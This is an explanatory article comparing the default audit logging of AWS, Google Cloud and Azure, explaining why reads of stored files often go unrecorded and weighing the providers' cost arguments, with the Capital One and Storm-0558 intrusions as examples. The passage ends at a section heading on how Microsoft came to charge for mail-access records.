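# Cloud data-access logs that are off by default or sold as a premium feature

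## What does a cloud audit log record?

Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out storage, computing power and office software over the internet. For each customer, they keep an audit log, a record of who did what to which resource and when. A customer who suspects a break-in depends heavily on this log, because the provider owns the machines and the customer cannot inspect them for evidence.

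Cloud providers automatically record changes to a customer's configuration, such as a change in who may open a store of files, but they often record reads of the files themselves only if the customer turns that logging on or buys a more expensive plan. When reads aren't logged, someone with a stolen but working credential can copy data out of its owner's control (exfiltration) without leaving a record that the owner can see. The US State Department noticed the 2023 Storm-0558 intrusion into its email through a log it had paid extra for.

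### One stolen key

Suppose a programmer publishes some code and forgets to remove an access key, which is a pair of codes that a program presents instead of a user name and password. The key opens an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and the account holds files in S3, the AWS storage service. AWS's *The anatomy of ransomware event targeting data residing in Amazon S3* identifies accidentally disclosed access keys as the most common origin of the S3 ransom cases that the company's incident responders see.

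Suppose an intruder finds an AWS account's access key and sends three requests. ListBuckets returns the names of the account's buckets, the containers in which S3 keeps files. GetBucketPolicy shows who may open one of them. GetObject downloads a file. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, the AWS audit log, CloudTrail, by default records requests about buckets but not requests for the files inside them. The owner can therefore look up the first two requests for 90 days but will find no entry for the download.

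When the owner opens the log the next morning, they can see that someone used the programmer's key to look around. The log shows nothing after that. The intruder may have lost interest or may have downloaded every file in the bucket, and the entries would be the same either way. If the intruder had changed the bucket's policy to give an outside account access, the log would have recorded that request (PutBucketPolicy) by default.

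Encryption can leave indirect evidence of a download. If the owner encrypts the files with a key held in AWS's key management service, reading them requires that key. AWS's *Logging management events* lists decryption among the actions that CloudTrail includes unless the customer filters them out. The log entry records the use of the key, but the download itself still has no entry.

### Objects, buckets and requests

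S3 is an object storage service, a type of cloud service that keeps files, called objects, in named buckets and serves them on request. An object can be a photograph, a database backup, a bank's customer records or the weights of an AI model. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If a thief uses a stolen credential to copy the weights, the owner can cancel the credential and lock the bucket, but the thief can still run the copy on their own hardware.

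Every action on a bucket or an object reaches the provider as a request to its application programming interface (API), the set of named commands that the service accepts. For example, PutObject stores a file, GetObject fetches it, and DeleteObject removes it. Scripts send these requests, and so does the provider's website when a person clicks a button. The provider has to receive and check each request anyway, so it can record many kinds of activity in one log. A few entries don't come from API requests, such as those CloudTrail records when a user signs in to the website.

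### Management events and data events

AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* distinguishes management events from data events, and what the provider logs by default depends on this distinction. A management event is a logged action on configuration, such as giving a user new permissions, creating a network or switching on the logging itself. A data event is a logged action on or in the resource itself, such as storing, reading or deleting files in a bucket. Engineers also describe this as the distinction between the control plane and the data plane.

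CloudTrail logs management events by default, but it logs data events only if the customer turns this on. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, data events are often high in volume and AWS charges extra to log them. For example, a company might change a bucket's policy (a management event) twice a year, while its website fetches images from that bucket (data events) all day.

Data events include writes as well as reads, and CloudTrail marks separately whether an action was read-only. Uploading a file is a data event that reads nothing. Looking up a bucket's policy is a management event, even though it is a read, because it reads configuration. The entries that would expose the thief in the example are data events that read content, and read logging means recording those entries.

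Providers differ in which requests they log by default. According to Google's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, the logs that record bucket listings and access policy lookups stay off until the customer enables them, so none of the intruder's three requests would be logged on Google Cloud by default.

### What one entry holds

With read logging on, each download produces an entry. AWS publishes a sample for a GetObject request in S3 Tables, the part of S3 meant for tabular data. These are its main fields:

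| Field | Value in the sample |
|---|---|
| eventTime | 2024-11-22, 17:12:25 UTC |
| userIdentity | user "myUserName", with account number and access key ID |
| sourceIPAddress | 192.0.2.0 |
| userAgent | aws-cli/2.18.5 |
| eventName | GetObject |
| requestParameters | the file "product-info.json" |
| responseElements | null |

A theft from the American bank Capital One shows how such fields can be useful. In March 2019, someone copied credit card applications, probably tens of millions, from the bank's cloud storage. The bank's logs recorded reads of individual files. In *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, FBI agent Martini (2019) described how the intruder used a misconfigured firewall to obtain a working credential, listed more than 700 buckets or folders, and copied the contents of some. Much of his account rests on what Capital One told him about its logs.

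The time is when the provider completed the request, in coordinated universal time, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. CloudTrail does not store entries in order, so an investigator needs the time to rebuild the sequence. The time can also help link a log to other evidence. In its logs for 21 April 2019, Capital One found a bucket-listing command whose time matched the timestamp of a file on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The file's web address contained the suspect's full name.

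The identity field names a credential, so the investigator has to work out whether the rightful holder or a thief was using it. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists what the field can hold, including the user and the access key ID. For temporary credentials, the field can also hold the role behind them (a set of permissions that people or programs take on for a while), the time of issue, and whether the user had passed a second sign-in check, such as a code from a device. These details help an owner work out which key to cancel and how long the session may have been running. At Capital One, the entries bore the name of a role ending in "WAF-Role", which was genuine and had permission to do what it did. The bucket listings revealed the misuse afterwards, because the role never listed buckets in the ordinary course of business.

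The source address identifies the computer that sent the request, or at least the last one in the chain. Addresses in Capital One's log entries led to exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and to IPredator, a company that sells virtual private network connections, which also hide it. These addresses did not give the bank a name, but the FBI found a list of server addresses on the suspect's GitHub account, all controlled by IPredator. An address can link several visits to one another, and to activity on another website, even when it does not identify the person using it.

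The userAgent field gives the name of the software that sent the request, here the AWS command-line tool. It can help distinguish a person typing commands from the customer's usual application, but it is weak evidence because the sending software supplies the text and an intruder can change it.

Of the fields in a log entry, the action matters most for determining whether data was stolen. ListBuckets returns bucket names, so an intruder who got no further has taken no files. GetObject returns a file's contents. Without GetObject entries, an investigator can establish that someone could have copied the data but must guess whether they did.

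The request parameters identify the file, so its owner can work out whose information was taken and compare the access with the file's usual pattern of use. Capital One could tell Martini that, between 1 January and 20 July 2019, the role had opened one of the taken files only on 22 March. A single access in more than six months, from an address belonging to a privacy service, is hard to explain as routine work.

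The result is the least obvious field to read, because CloudTrail adds an error code only when a request fails, and the investigator has to infer success from its absence. A run of refusals often means that someone is testing a stolen key to see what it can access, and AWS mentions a rise in failed requests as a possible early warning. For requests that only read data, the field for the provider's response is always empty, as in the sample. The log therefore shows that a file was sent but not what it contained, so the owner needs the original or a backup to assess the damage.

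### Three ways for a record to be missing

After a break-in, a company may report that it had no log of what the intruder took. This can mean three different things, and the remedy depends on which one is true.

The provider may never have created the record, as in the example of the stolen key. Google Cloud says its own data-access logs "aren't written unless explicitly enabled". Turning the setting on after a theft helps only with later thefts, and neither payment nor a court order can produce entries that were never written.

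A provider may also charge extra for the record. Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of mail and office software, has two levels of audit log, Purview Audit (Standard) and Purview Audit (Premium). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notes in its *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* that entries for access to mail items were once available only to Premium subscribers. CISA does not say whether Microsoft created those entries for other customers but hid them, or did not create them at all. Customers would notice no difference before a break-in, but it would matter a great deal afterwards, because the provider could hand over the entries only if they existed.

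Sometimes the customer has access to the record but nobody examines it. Capital One may be an example. The intruder copied files on 22 March 2019. By Martini's account, the bank learned of the theft on 17 July, nearly four months later, when a stranger emailed its address for security tips and pointed to the file on GitHub. The logs were very useful for reconstructing the theft, but Martini does not say whether anyone at the bank had looked at the March entries before the email arrived. Someone may have seen them and taken them for normal traffic.

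Large organisations try to avoid this with a security information and event management system (SIEM), which gathers logs from many sources and raises alerts when entries match a suspicious pattern. If a customer's read logging is off, the system has no read entries to check for such patterns.

A record can also be lost when its retention period ends, which is how long a provider or customer keeps a log before deleting it. If Capital One had kept its logs for only 90 days, the oldest entries left on the day of the email would have dated from 18 April. The bank would have found the bucket listing of 21 April but no record of the files copied in March.

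## Which file reads do Amazon, Google and Microsoft leave unrecorded by default?

By default, Amazon, Google and Microsoft leave nearly all file reads unrecorded, including individual downloads from object storage. Google makes an exception for parts of BigQuery, its data warehouse, but not for ordinary files. The companies differ more in how customers turn on read logging and in how much each log entry reveals about who read the file.

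### Amazon: creating a trail is not enough

CloudTrail's Event history, the 90-day list that comes with an AWS account, never holds data events. To keep them, the customer has to create either a trail, which delivers log files to a bucket, or an event data store, which is a searchable database. A trail collects only management events unless the customer selects others too, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*. A company can therefore see log files arriving in its bucket and wrongly assume that they include downloads.

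To record data events, the customer writes an event selector, a rule that determines which ones CloudTrail keeps. Basic selectors cover only three resource types: objects in ordinary S3 buckets, tables in the DynamoDB database, and functions in Lambda, a service that runs small programs on request. Advanced selectors cover every type CloudTrail supports and can also filter by the request's name, whether it only reads, and the bucket or object it targets. Customers who want everything can pick the ready-made "Log all events" template.

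The customer has to add each type of resource explicitly, and AWS now lists more than a hundred types. Ten of them cover S3 and related services, with separate types for ordinary buckets, tables and a faster class of storage called S3 Express One Zone. Snapshots of virtual disks are another type. A company that turned on read logging for its ordinary buckets a few years ago, and has since moved some files to a newer kind of storage, may have lost its record of reads of those files without anyone changing a logging setting.

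A selector can also be too narrow in a less visible way. In one of AWS's worked examples, a customer asks CloudTrail to log only write events, and only for objects in one bucket whose names begin with "my-images". CloudTrail then treats three requests as follows:

| Request | Logged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete my-images/example.jpg | Yes | A write, and the name matches |
| Delete a file under my-videos | No | The name doesn't match |
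| Download my-images/example.jpg | No | The name matches, but the request is a read |

A thief could copy every image without leaving a log entry, even though this customer pays for data events and would truthfully say on a security questionnaire that they are switched on. Asking a company whether it logs GetObject requests, and for which buckets, is probably more useful than asking whether it logs data events.

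AWS supports object-level logging for S3 Express One Zone, although its older documentation describes this as unsupported. AWS's *Document history* dates the change to 9 July 2024, and the current list of resource types includes the storage class. Logging activity in its containers, which AWS calls directory buckets, requires an advanced selector. A basic selector misses them even if the customer ticks the box for all S3 buckets in the account.

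### Where the AWS entries go

Each GetObject request that matches a selector produces an entry with the time, credential, address and file name. S3 entries usually also include the number of bytes sent, in a supplementary field called bytesTransferredOut.

CloudTrail delivers its log files to a bucket the customer chooses. The same trail shouldn't record that bucket's data events, because CloudTrail would then log each delivery as a write and include that entry in the next delivery. AWS suggests using a bucket in a separate account so that one place can hold the logs for many buckets. The separation also makes it harder for a thief who controls the first account to delete the evidence.

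The customer decides how long to keep the entries. AWS recommends a lifecycle rule, which deletes files from a bucket after a set period. Without such a rule, the files stay there. The console's Event history doesn't show the entries, so an investigator has to search the files with a query tool such as Athena, which AWS sells.

Many thefts involve two AWS accounts, the owner's and the thief's. For example, an intruder might change a bucket's policy to admit an outside account, then use that account to download the files. According to AWS, CloudTrail delivers the entry for such a read to both the account that made the request and the bucket's owner, provided that each has set up read logging. The bucket's owner gets the entry even if a third account owns the object. If the owner has read logging off, the only entry for the theft may be in the thief's account, and then only if the thief chose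 to log it.

### What aggregation throws away

Busy buckets can produce thousands of data events a minute, a major reason customers hesitate to log them. In November 2025, AWS introduced aggregated events, which condense data events into five-minute summaries (AWS, 2025). This was the biggest change to AWS's read logging in the past two years, but AWS still doesn't log reads by default. The summaries cost extra, and only customers who already collect data events can get them.

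AWS's *Aggregating data events* describes three templates, which group events by request, by resource or by user. One sample record covers 19:20 to 19:25 and counts 1,000 PutObject requests, of which 800 went to one bucket, 150 to a second and 50 to a third. These counts make a sudden rise easy to spot, but the sample names only buckets, so a similar summary of downloads would not show which files were downloaded.

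The first of two less obvious losses is the record of which user, source address and software went together. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for aggregated events* shows that a summary can count events by each of these, but only separately. Suppose a summary covers 30 downloads, of which role A made 20 and role B made 10, while 20 came from address X and 10 from address Y. Role A could have made anywhere from 10 to 20 of its downloads from X, and role B anywhere from none to all 10. If nobody at the company recognises Y, the owner can't tell from the summary which role was working from it, so they don't know which credential to cancel.

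These records also omit file size. The only statistic AWS allows in them is a count of events, so reading a small thumbnail and reading a 200-gigabyte archive each add one to the total. Stealing one very large file therefore barely changes the count.

None of this matters much if the customer also keeps the detailed events, and AWS presents the summaries as an addition to them. But AWS also shows customers how to reduce volume with a filter that sends only management events and summaries to other systems. A SIEM that receives only this filtered data gets no records of individual reads. The full entries are still in the log bucket if someone thinks to look there.

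At the same time, AWS also extended CloudTrail Insights, its automatic detection of unusual activity, to data events. One alert compares the rate of write requests with a baseline that can take up to 36 hours to build. The other tracks failed requests, including reads. Neither would go off if a thief with a working credential successfully downloaded ten thousand files, because that involves no writes or errors.

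### Server access logs and GuardDuty

AWS offers two other ways to watch reads of S3 objects, and both are optional.

S3 server access logs are an older feature that the customer turns on for each bucket. S3 writes a line of text for each request, with the requester, IP address, object and number of bytes sent, and puts the log files in another bucket. AWS has long described delivery as best-effort, so a line can arrive hours late or never. The logs are cheap and often good enough to show that somebody downloaded a file, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody did, because lines can be missing.

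GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, has an S3 Protection option that is designed to examine S3 data events through its own feed, so it doesn't depend on the customer logging them in a trail. This is the closest AWS comes to monitoring unlogged reads. But the customer receives alerts about behaviour that GuardDuty flags as suspicious, not the underlying list of reads. A company with GuardDuty and no read logging might learn of unusual activity by a role and still be unable to list the files it read.

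### Google Cloud: three switches

Google divides its audit logs by what a request does. Admin Activity logs record changes to configuration. They are always on, and the customer can't disable them. Everything else that a user does falls under Data Access logs, which come in three types. Google Cloud assigns Cloud Storage operations to them roughly like this:

| Type | Examples in Cloud Storage |
|---|---|
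| ADMIN_READ | Listing buckets, looking up a bucket's access policy |
| DATA_READ | Downloading an object, listing the objects in a bucket |
| DATA_WRITE | Uploading, deleting or moving an object |

According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, these logs are off by default for every service except some BigQuery ones. Customers can't turn off the logs for those services, so Google records reads of customer data for everyone in at least one large product. A few parts of BigQuery, such as the service for reserving capacity, still need logging enabled by hand.

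To turn on read logging, the customer opens the Audit Logs page of the Google Cloud console, selects Cloud Storage, ticks the box for data reads and saves. Each of the three log types is enabled separately. ADMIN_READ records an intruder listing the buckets and DATA_READ records them reading the files, so a customer who enables only one of these will miss the other activity.

The customer can make the same choice for a single project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation. A project or folder can add to the logging required at a higher level but can't remove any of it. The customer can also set a default that covers services Google launches later. That seems like a better design than Amazon's, where somebody has to keep adding resource types by name.

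The customer can exempt a principal (a user, a group or a program's account) from Data Access logging, for example to keep an automated test from filling the log. Exemptions add up as the settings do, but this works less well because a project can't cancel an exemption that the organisation has granted. If a thief steals an exempted program's credential, downloads made with it leave no entry, even though the console shows read logging as on. Programs that read a lot are the most tempting to exempt, and they are also likely to have access to many files.

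#### Reads that Google misses even with logging on

Google's audit logs don't track access to public objects. If an intruder with the right permission changes a private file's access list so that anyone can open it, Google automatically records that change because it is a change to configuration. But the download that follows doesn't appear in the audit logs, even if the customer has enabled all three types of optional log. Google also doesn't automatically record an access list set when an object is created, so an intruder who makes a new public copy of the file would show up only in the optional logs. For public objects, Google points customers to usage logs, a separate facility.

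Google also removes the user's email address and network address from the log entry when a signed-in user downloads a file through a browser but outside Google's own console. The owner can see only that someone with access downloaded the file, and when.

Copying a file within Google Cloud Storage produces two log entries, one for the read and one for the write. For the kind of copy that Google calls a rewrite, the read entry includes the name of the destination bucket. If a thief copies files straight into their own bucket, the owner may therefore learn that bucket's name.

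Google keeps Data Access logs in a log store called _Default, normally for 30 days, unless the customer sends them elsewhere. Viewing them requires a special permission that the general Editor role lacks, as does the ordinary Logs Viewer role, which only lets people see logs of configuration changes. An investigator without this permission could find no downloads in the log and wrongly conclude that nobody had turned on read logging.

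### Azure: records that go nowhere

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, calls an object a blob and a bucket a container, and groups containers into storage accounts. Its activity log records configuration changes and needs no setup. Separate logs, called resource logs, cover requests to the files themselves.

According to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*, Azure generates resource logs automatically but doesn't collect or store them until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, which specifies the log categories to keep and where to send them. A customer who hasn't created one before a theft has no stored log of which files were read, just like a Google customer whose entries were never written.

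Azure Storage has three log categories, StorageRead, StorageWrite and StorageDelete. As on the other two clouds, a customer can log changes and deletions without logging downloads. *Cloud forensics* (Azed, Dreymann and P, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, confirms that the logs are off by default and that turning them on needs no special licence, although Microsoft charges for the volume of logs. Listing containers and listing blobs are recorded in the same optional log. A default Azure account therefore keeps no record of an intruder browsing it before downloading anything. The same is true on Google, whereas AWS would at least have recorded the bucket listing.

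The diagnostic setting can send entries to Log Analytics (Azure's searchable log store), to another storage account, or to outside systems such as a SIEM. It can't send them to the storage account being monitored, for the same reason that AWS customers shouldn't turn on logging for a bucket that stores logs. In Log Analytics, the customer sets how long each table keeps its entries. In a storage account, entries can stay indefinitely, and Microsoft recommends storing them where nobody can alter them, which would also stop an intruder from deleting them.

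Of the three providers, Azure's log entries give the most detail about how much data was read. Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists a field for the size of the response and another, downloadRange, for the part of the file that the request fetched. If the range is 0 to 1023, only the first 1,024 bytes left the account. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* includes a query that adds up the bytes read from each container, which an owner could run after a break-in.

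Microsoft logs storage requests on a best-effort basis, so a missing entry doesn't prove that no download took place.

#### Shared keys and signed links

Azure's log entries identify who read a file less reliably, depending on the access method. When a user signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, the entry includes an identifier that the owner can look up, but with two other methods it includes no name.

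Microsoft says that two ways of accessing Azure storage, account keys and shared access signatures (SAS), "provide no means of auditing individual identities". Azure creates two keys for each storage account. They give full access to its data and never expire, and in many organisations several people and programs are likely to share them. A SAS is a signed link that allows certain actions for a set time, and anyone who has the link can use it. To work out who used a key or link, the owner has to rely on the source address and the name of the software.

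The log does hold a hash of the credential, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from it. To find which signed link was used, the owner can extract and decode the signature from each link it has issued, compute its SHA-256 hash and compare that with the hash in the log. If the owner also kept a list of who received which link, a match points to a recipient, though someone may have stolen the link from them. The hash also shows when requests from different addresses used the same link, so an intruder who keeps switching networks can still be recognised as one visitor.

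The method fails if the thief made the link, because the owner's list would have no match for it. Anyone with the account key can sign a new link, and Azed and colleagues warn that the logs don't show when someone does this. A newer kind of link, the user delegation SAS, is easier to trace to its creator, who must first request a signing key under their own Entra ID identity. Azure records that request and the name in the storage log, but only if the customer had already set up logging.

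Logs of activity in Azure Storage Explorer, Microsoft's desktop program for browsing files, can also mislead investigators. When someone uses the program with an account key, the log attributes the first requests, which list containers and blobs, to the account key, but attributes the downloads that follow to a shared access signature (SAS), a type of signed link. An investigator who looked only at the downloads would search for a leaked link when the thief held the key to the whole account. Replacing the key is the right response, but it also cancels every link signed with it, including those that the company's own programs rely on.

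Microsoft advises moving to Entra ID and blocking the other two methods, which would improve the log more than any logging setting could.

Azure logs reads of public files better than Google does. With logging on, it records successful anonymous reads, although it omits most failed ones. An owner who discovers that a container was open to the internet can therefore see which files strangers read.

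#### What Azure counts for everyone

Azure keeps some totals, called metrics, even without a diagnostic setting. The egress metric measures the bytes leaving a storage account each minute, and the customer can split it by type of request and type of credential. It doesn't identify files, users or addresses. It also includes traffic to other parts of Azure, so a nightly backup looks much like a theft. Microsoft suggests an alert when daily egress exceeds 500 gibibytes (about 537 gigabytes). That alert would catch someone quickly emptying a large account, but not someone who took a few important files.

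### The three defaults compared

| | Amazon S3 | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Blob Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged without action | Configuration changes, bucket listings and policy lookups | Configuration changes only | Configuration changes, plus totals of bytes and requests |
| Must be enabled | Data events for each type of storage, with reads included | DATA_READ for downloads, ADMIN_READ for bucket listings | StorageRead |
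| How | A trail or event data store with an event selector | The Audit Logs page or the project's access policy | A diagnostic setting |
| Where the log goes | For a trail, a bucket the customer chooses | The _Default log store, unless rerouted | Log Analytics, another storage account or an outside system |
| Retention | Until the customer's lifecycle rule deletes it | Normally 30 days, adjustable | Set by the customer, indefinite in a storage account |
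| Records identity? | Yes, as a user, role or key | Yes, but blank for some browser downloads and absent for exempted users | Yes with Entra ID, otherwise only a hash of the key or link |
| Records bytes sent? | Usually | Not among the fields in Google's storage guide | Yes, with the range downloaded |

Amazon's default logs are the most useful of the three because they at least show that someone was exploring the account. When all logging is turned on, Azure gives the best record of how much data left, provided the customer has also blocked the use of shared keys. Google's logging is the easiest to configure across a large organisation, but it is also the most likely to leave investigators without a byte count.

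Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not seem to have changed their defaults for logging file reads in 2025 or 2026. AWS's documentation still listed data events as off by default in August 2026, and Google's still listed Data Access logs as off by default in September 2026. Azed and colleagues described Azure's storage logs as off by default in September 2025.

Azure has changed how customers set log retention. Diagnostic settings used to include an option to delete logs from a storage account after a chosen number of days. Microsoft disabled it everywhere on 30 September 2025, according to its *Migrate from diagnostic settings storage retention to Azure Storage lifecycle management*. Customers now need a lifecycle rule to delete old logs automatically, as on AWS. Those who didn't notice the change will presumably keep logs longer than they intended, which costs money but could help an investigation.

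### The same download from two accounts

Suppose at 03:12 UTC on a Sunday, someone with a stolen credential lists a company's buckets and downloads a 5 GiB database backup. The company has either kept the default logging settings or turned on read logging.

On AWS with default settings, Monday's Event history shows the bucket listing but not the download. If the company had a trail with a selector for reads of that bucket, the log would also contain GetObject entries naming the downloaded file. If its SIEM received only aggregated events, the security team would see slightly more downloads than usual between 03:10 and 03:15, and would have to check the log bucket for the file's name.

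By default, Google logs neither the thief's bucket listing nor the download. If the company has enabled DATA_READ, the log records the download, the account that made it and the IP address it came from. The bucket listing is logged only if the company has also enabled ADMIN_READ. If the thief had used a browser with a stolen login, the download entry would name the file but omit the user and the IP address.

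On a default Azure account, the egress chart rises by about 5 GiB at around 03:12, and the company can see that the requests were downloads and which type of credential they used. The rise is a clue if the account normally has no traffic on Sundays, but it doesn't stand out if the account serves video to the public. Either way, it is far below the suggested alert threshold of 500 GiB.

With StorageRead switched on, Azure would log each read of the backup. Programs often fetch large files in pieces. This backup would produce 1,280 entries if each piece were 4 mebibytes, the size of the range in Microsoft's sample entry. The company could add up the ranges to check whether the thief got the whole file. But if the thief had used the account key, the entries would show only an IP address and a hash of the key, not a name.

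## Why is the logging of reads switched off or sold in a dearer plan?

Providers mostly cite cost. Customers read files far more often than they change settings, so logging reads produces many more entries. Somebody has to pay to store and process these entries, and many customers would never look at them. Critics reply that customers can't tell before a break-in which entries they will need, and that providers make money by selling access to those logs as an upgrade.

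At AWS's current list prices, cost is a good reason to leave read logging off for buckets that serve billions of small reads a month. It is a weak reason for a bucket of backups, contracts or AI model weights, where a complete record of reads typically costs between a few cents and a few tens of dollars a month. Cost also explains little about Microsoft 365, because an organisation that wanted to see who had read a mailbox had to buy a better licence or an add-on, however few log entries its staff produced.

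### The providers' case

AWS always charges for data events, whereas the first copy of a customer's management events is free, according to its billing guide. Because data events are so numerous, AWS recommends narrow selectors to keep the bill down. On *Amazon Security Lake*, a sales page for its log-gathering service, AWS says customers can now keep logs that were "previously unfeasible to store". A sales page is poor evidence, but many security teams would probably describe their own logs the same way.

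In June 2024, a member of Congress asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, why it had taken a major Chinese intrusion for the company to give customers more of their logs. According to Axios' *Microsoft takes its apology tour around Washington* (2024), Smith said Microsoft had focused on the "real costs" of keeping logs and that he wished it had moved faster.

In 2021, Microsoft presented its limits on log retention as a matter of customer choice. It kept most customers' Microsoft 365 logs for 90 days. To keep them longer, customers could store copies themselves, use another security company, or pay Microsoft to hold them for a year or more. In July 2023, Microsoft still referred to customers' "varying preferences."

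That is a reasonable argument about retention, since a bank that already copies every entry into its own SIEM doesn't need a second copy at Microsoft. But it doesn't work for entries that Microsoft left out of the cheaper plan, because a customer can't store an entry it never receives.

### What it costs to record a read

AWS charges $0.10 to deliver 100,000 data events to a customer's bucket. AWS's *Amazon S3* lists a price of $0.0004 per 1,000 GET requests from standard storage, or $0.04 per 100,000. Recording a read therefore costs two and a half times as much as making it.

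The ratio often overstates how much logging adds to the cost of a download, because the request is often the cheapest part. AWS also charges for data sent to the internet, and its example rate from Ireland is $0.09 per gigabyte. At that rate, logging roughly triples the cost of downloading a 1 KB file but adds only about a tenth to the cost of a 100 KB file. For much larger files, the logging charge is negligible. Transfers within one AWS region are free, so the ratio of two and a half still applies to them.

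The table below applies the request and logging prices to four cases. The last column assumes that an entry is 1,500 bytes before compression and that a SIEM costs $4 per gigabyte ingested. Both figures are rough guesses, and SIEM contracts vary a lot, but the rows differ so widely that better guesses wouldn't change the overall pattern.

| Reads in a month | Read requests | Log entries | Sending the entries to a SIEM |
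|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion reads of small files | $4,000 | $10,000 | About $56,000 |
| 1 million reads of documents | $0.40 | $1 | About $6 |
| One full download of a 2 TB file | 1 cent | 3 cents | About 17 cents |
| 1,000 machines each loading that file once | $12.50 | $31 | About $175 |

A 2 TB file might hold the weights of a large AI model. A program that downloads it in 64 MB pieces makes 2,000,000 ÷ 64 = 31,250 requests, each of which produces a log entry. Downloading it in 8 MB pieces would raise the number of entries to 250,000 and the cost of logging the download to 25 cents.

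If the 1,000 machines reloaded the file every day for a month, the log entries would cost about $940. Anyone renting that many machines able to run such a model is already paying thousands of dollars an hour for them. A small company, to which $940 would matter, doesn't rent on that scale.

If a thief downloaded the file over the internet, the owner would be charged about $180 for bandwidth at the Irish rate, whereas recording the theft would have cost 3 cents. If the thief copied the file into another AWS account in the same region, the transfer would be free and almost no sign of it would appear on the owner's bill.

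#### Storage and searching

Smith stressed the cost of storage, but it is the smallest cost in this calculation. AWS estimates that log files typically become five to ten times larger when unzipped, so the 10 billion entries in the first row would take up 1,400 to 2,800 GB when compressed. One AWS example of long-term log retention uses a rate of $0.023 per gigabyte a month. At that rate, a customer who kept a year of such logs would pay roughly $400 to $800 a month for storage, less than a tenth of the $10,000 that AWS charges to deliver each month's entries.

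Searching the entries costs more. AWS charges a total of $0.75 per gigabyte to send CloudTrail entries straight to CloudWatch Logs, its searchable log store, which would be about $10,500 for the 10 billion entries. A commercial SIEM could cost several times that. A security team that objects to the cost of read logging may well be thinking of its SIEM bill. It can cut that bill without switching the logging off by leaving the full entries in a bucket and searching them only after an alarm.

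The five-minute summaries that AWS introduced in 2025 are another compromise. They cost a further $0.03 per 100,000 events, or $3,000 for 10 billion. A customer who sent only the summaries to its SIEM would pay a little over $13,000 a month instead of about $66,000, but the SIEM would hold much less detail.

#### Does the price follow the cost?

AWS's price list gives some reason to doubt that what customers pay for logging follows what it costs the provider. After the free first copy, AWS charges $2.00 to deliver 100,000 management events, twenty times its price for data events. Both kinds of entry have largely the same fields, so it seems unlikely that one costs twenty times as much to produce as the other. AWS probably takes into account how many entries of each kind a customer is likely to have when it sets the prices.

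AWS also has to count every GET request to bill for it, so the extra cost of logging reads lies in writing, delivering and storing an entry for each one. An entry names the reader and the file, and it costs much more to keep than a running total.

### Which buckets does the cost argument cover?

Logging reads costs the most for buckets with a huge number of small reads, such as those that hold a website's pictures or the tiles of an online map. Much of that material is public, so a record of who read it has little security value. Leaving such buckets out of the log is sensible, and AWS's selectors allow it, but their cost doesn't justify leaving read logging off for all the others.

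Buckets that are both busy and sensitive are a harder case. A company might keep customer records in files that its analysts query all day, with each query reading many small pieces. At 10 billion reads a month, logging them all would cost $10,000, which is a real expense. The company could rely on the cheaper server access logs or log reads of only the most sensitive files, but either option weakens the evidence. The providers have a point about these buckets, though it is hard to say how common they are.

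Azure bills for logs by volume rather than by entry, so the exact figures would differ, but the same kinds of account would be expensive to log.

The risk of a large, unexpected bill is a better argument for AWS's default than the average cost. AWS shouldn't switch read logging on for everyone at today's prices, because the owner of a busy picture bucket could receive a $10,000 bill that they had never agreed to.

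But AWS could avoid the problem with a free allowance. Ten million read entries a month would be worth $10 per account at list price and would cover every case in the table except the busiest bucket and the thousand machines. AWS already gives each customer an allowance of similar value, 100 GB of free internet transfer a month, which is worth $9 at the Irish rate. For read logging, AWS would also have to provide somewhere to store the entries.

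### Can a buyer know which log it will need?

Some cloud customers, such as diplomats and bankers, know that people want to steal from them and can arrange to log reads in advance. The State Department had bought the better Microsoft licence before Storm-0558 broke in, and Capital One was recording reads before its data was stolen. A parts supplier that becomes a target because of a company it supplies has much less reason to expect an attack.

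A customer who regrets buying the cheap plan for most software can upgrade. Upgrading helps less with read logging, because a customer usually discovers the need for it from a read that has already happened and was not recorded.

A log also benefits people other than its buyer, which may be the best argument against leaving the decision to each buyer. The State Department had paid for the log that led it to warn Microsoft of an intrusion in 2023. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body that investigated major computer intrusions, the warning led Microsoft to identify 21 other affected organisations and 503 related users.

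Logging also affects the people described in the stored files, such as applicants for a Capital One credit card, who had no say in what the bank logged. A company that weighs only its own risk against its own bill will tend to buy less logging than would be best for everyone affected, even if the provider makes no profit on logs.

#### Logs that few customers read

Providers are probably right that most customers would rarely open a log of reads. A small firm has nobody to write detection rules or investigate false alarms. The Board partly agreed, noting that many customers would still need extra tools or outside help to analyse their logs.

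A log that nobody reads in an ordinary month can still be valuable after a break-in, when the customer hires investigators who know how to use it. Members of Congress made this case by analogy in 2021, and Business of Tech's *When lawmakers… sound like customers* (2021) collected several of their analogies from Politico. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, said, "As far as we know, Boeing doesn't charge extra for the black box." Representative Jim Langevin compared paying extra for logs to paying extra for airbags and brakes.

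Thompson's comparison to a flight recorder is better than the one to an airbag. An airbag protects the driver during the crash, but even the highest level of logging doesn't prevent a break-in, as KSTP's *SolarWinds hacking campaign puts Microsoft in the hot seat* pointed out. A flight recorder also goes unread on nearly every flight, and the lessons from it benefit passengers of other airlines. Airlines pay for flight recorders as part of the price of the aircraft, and customers would presumably pay for "free" logs in a similar way.

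### How Microsoft came to charge for records of mail access

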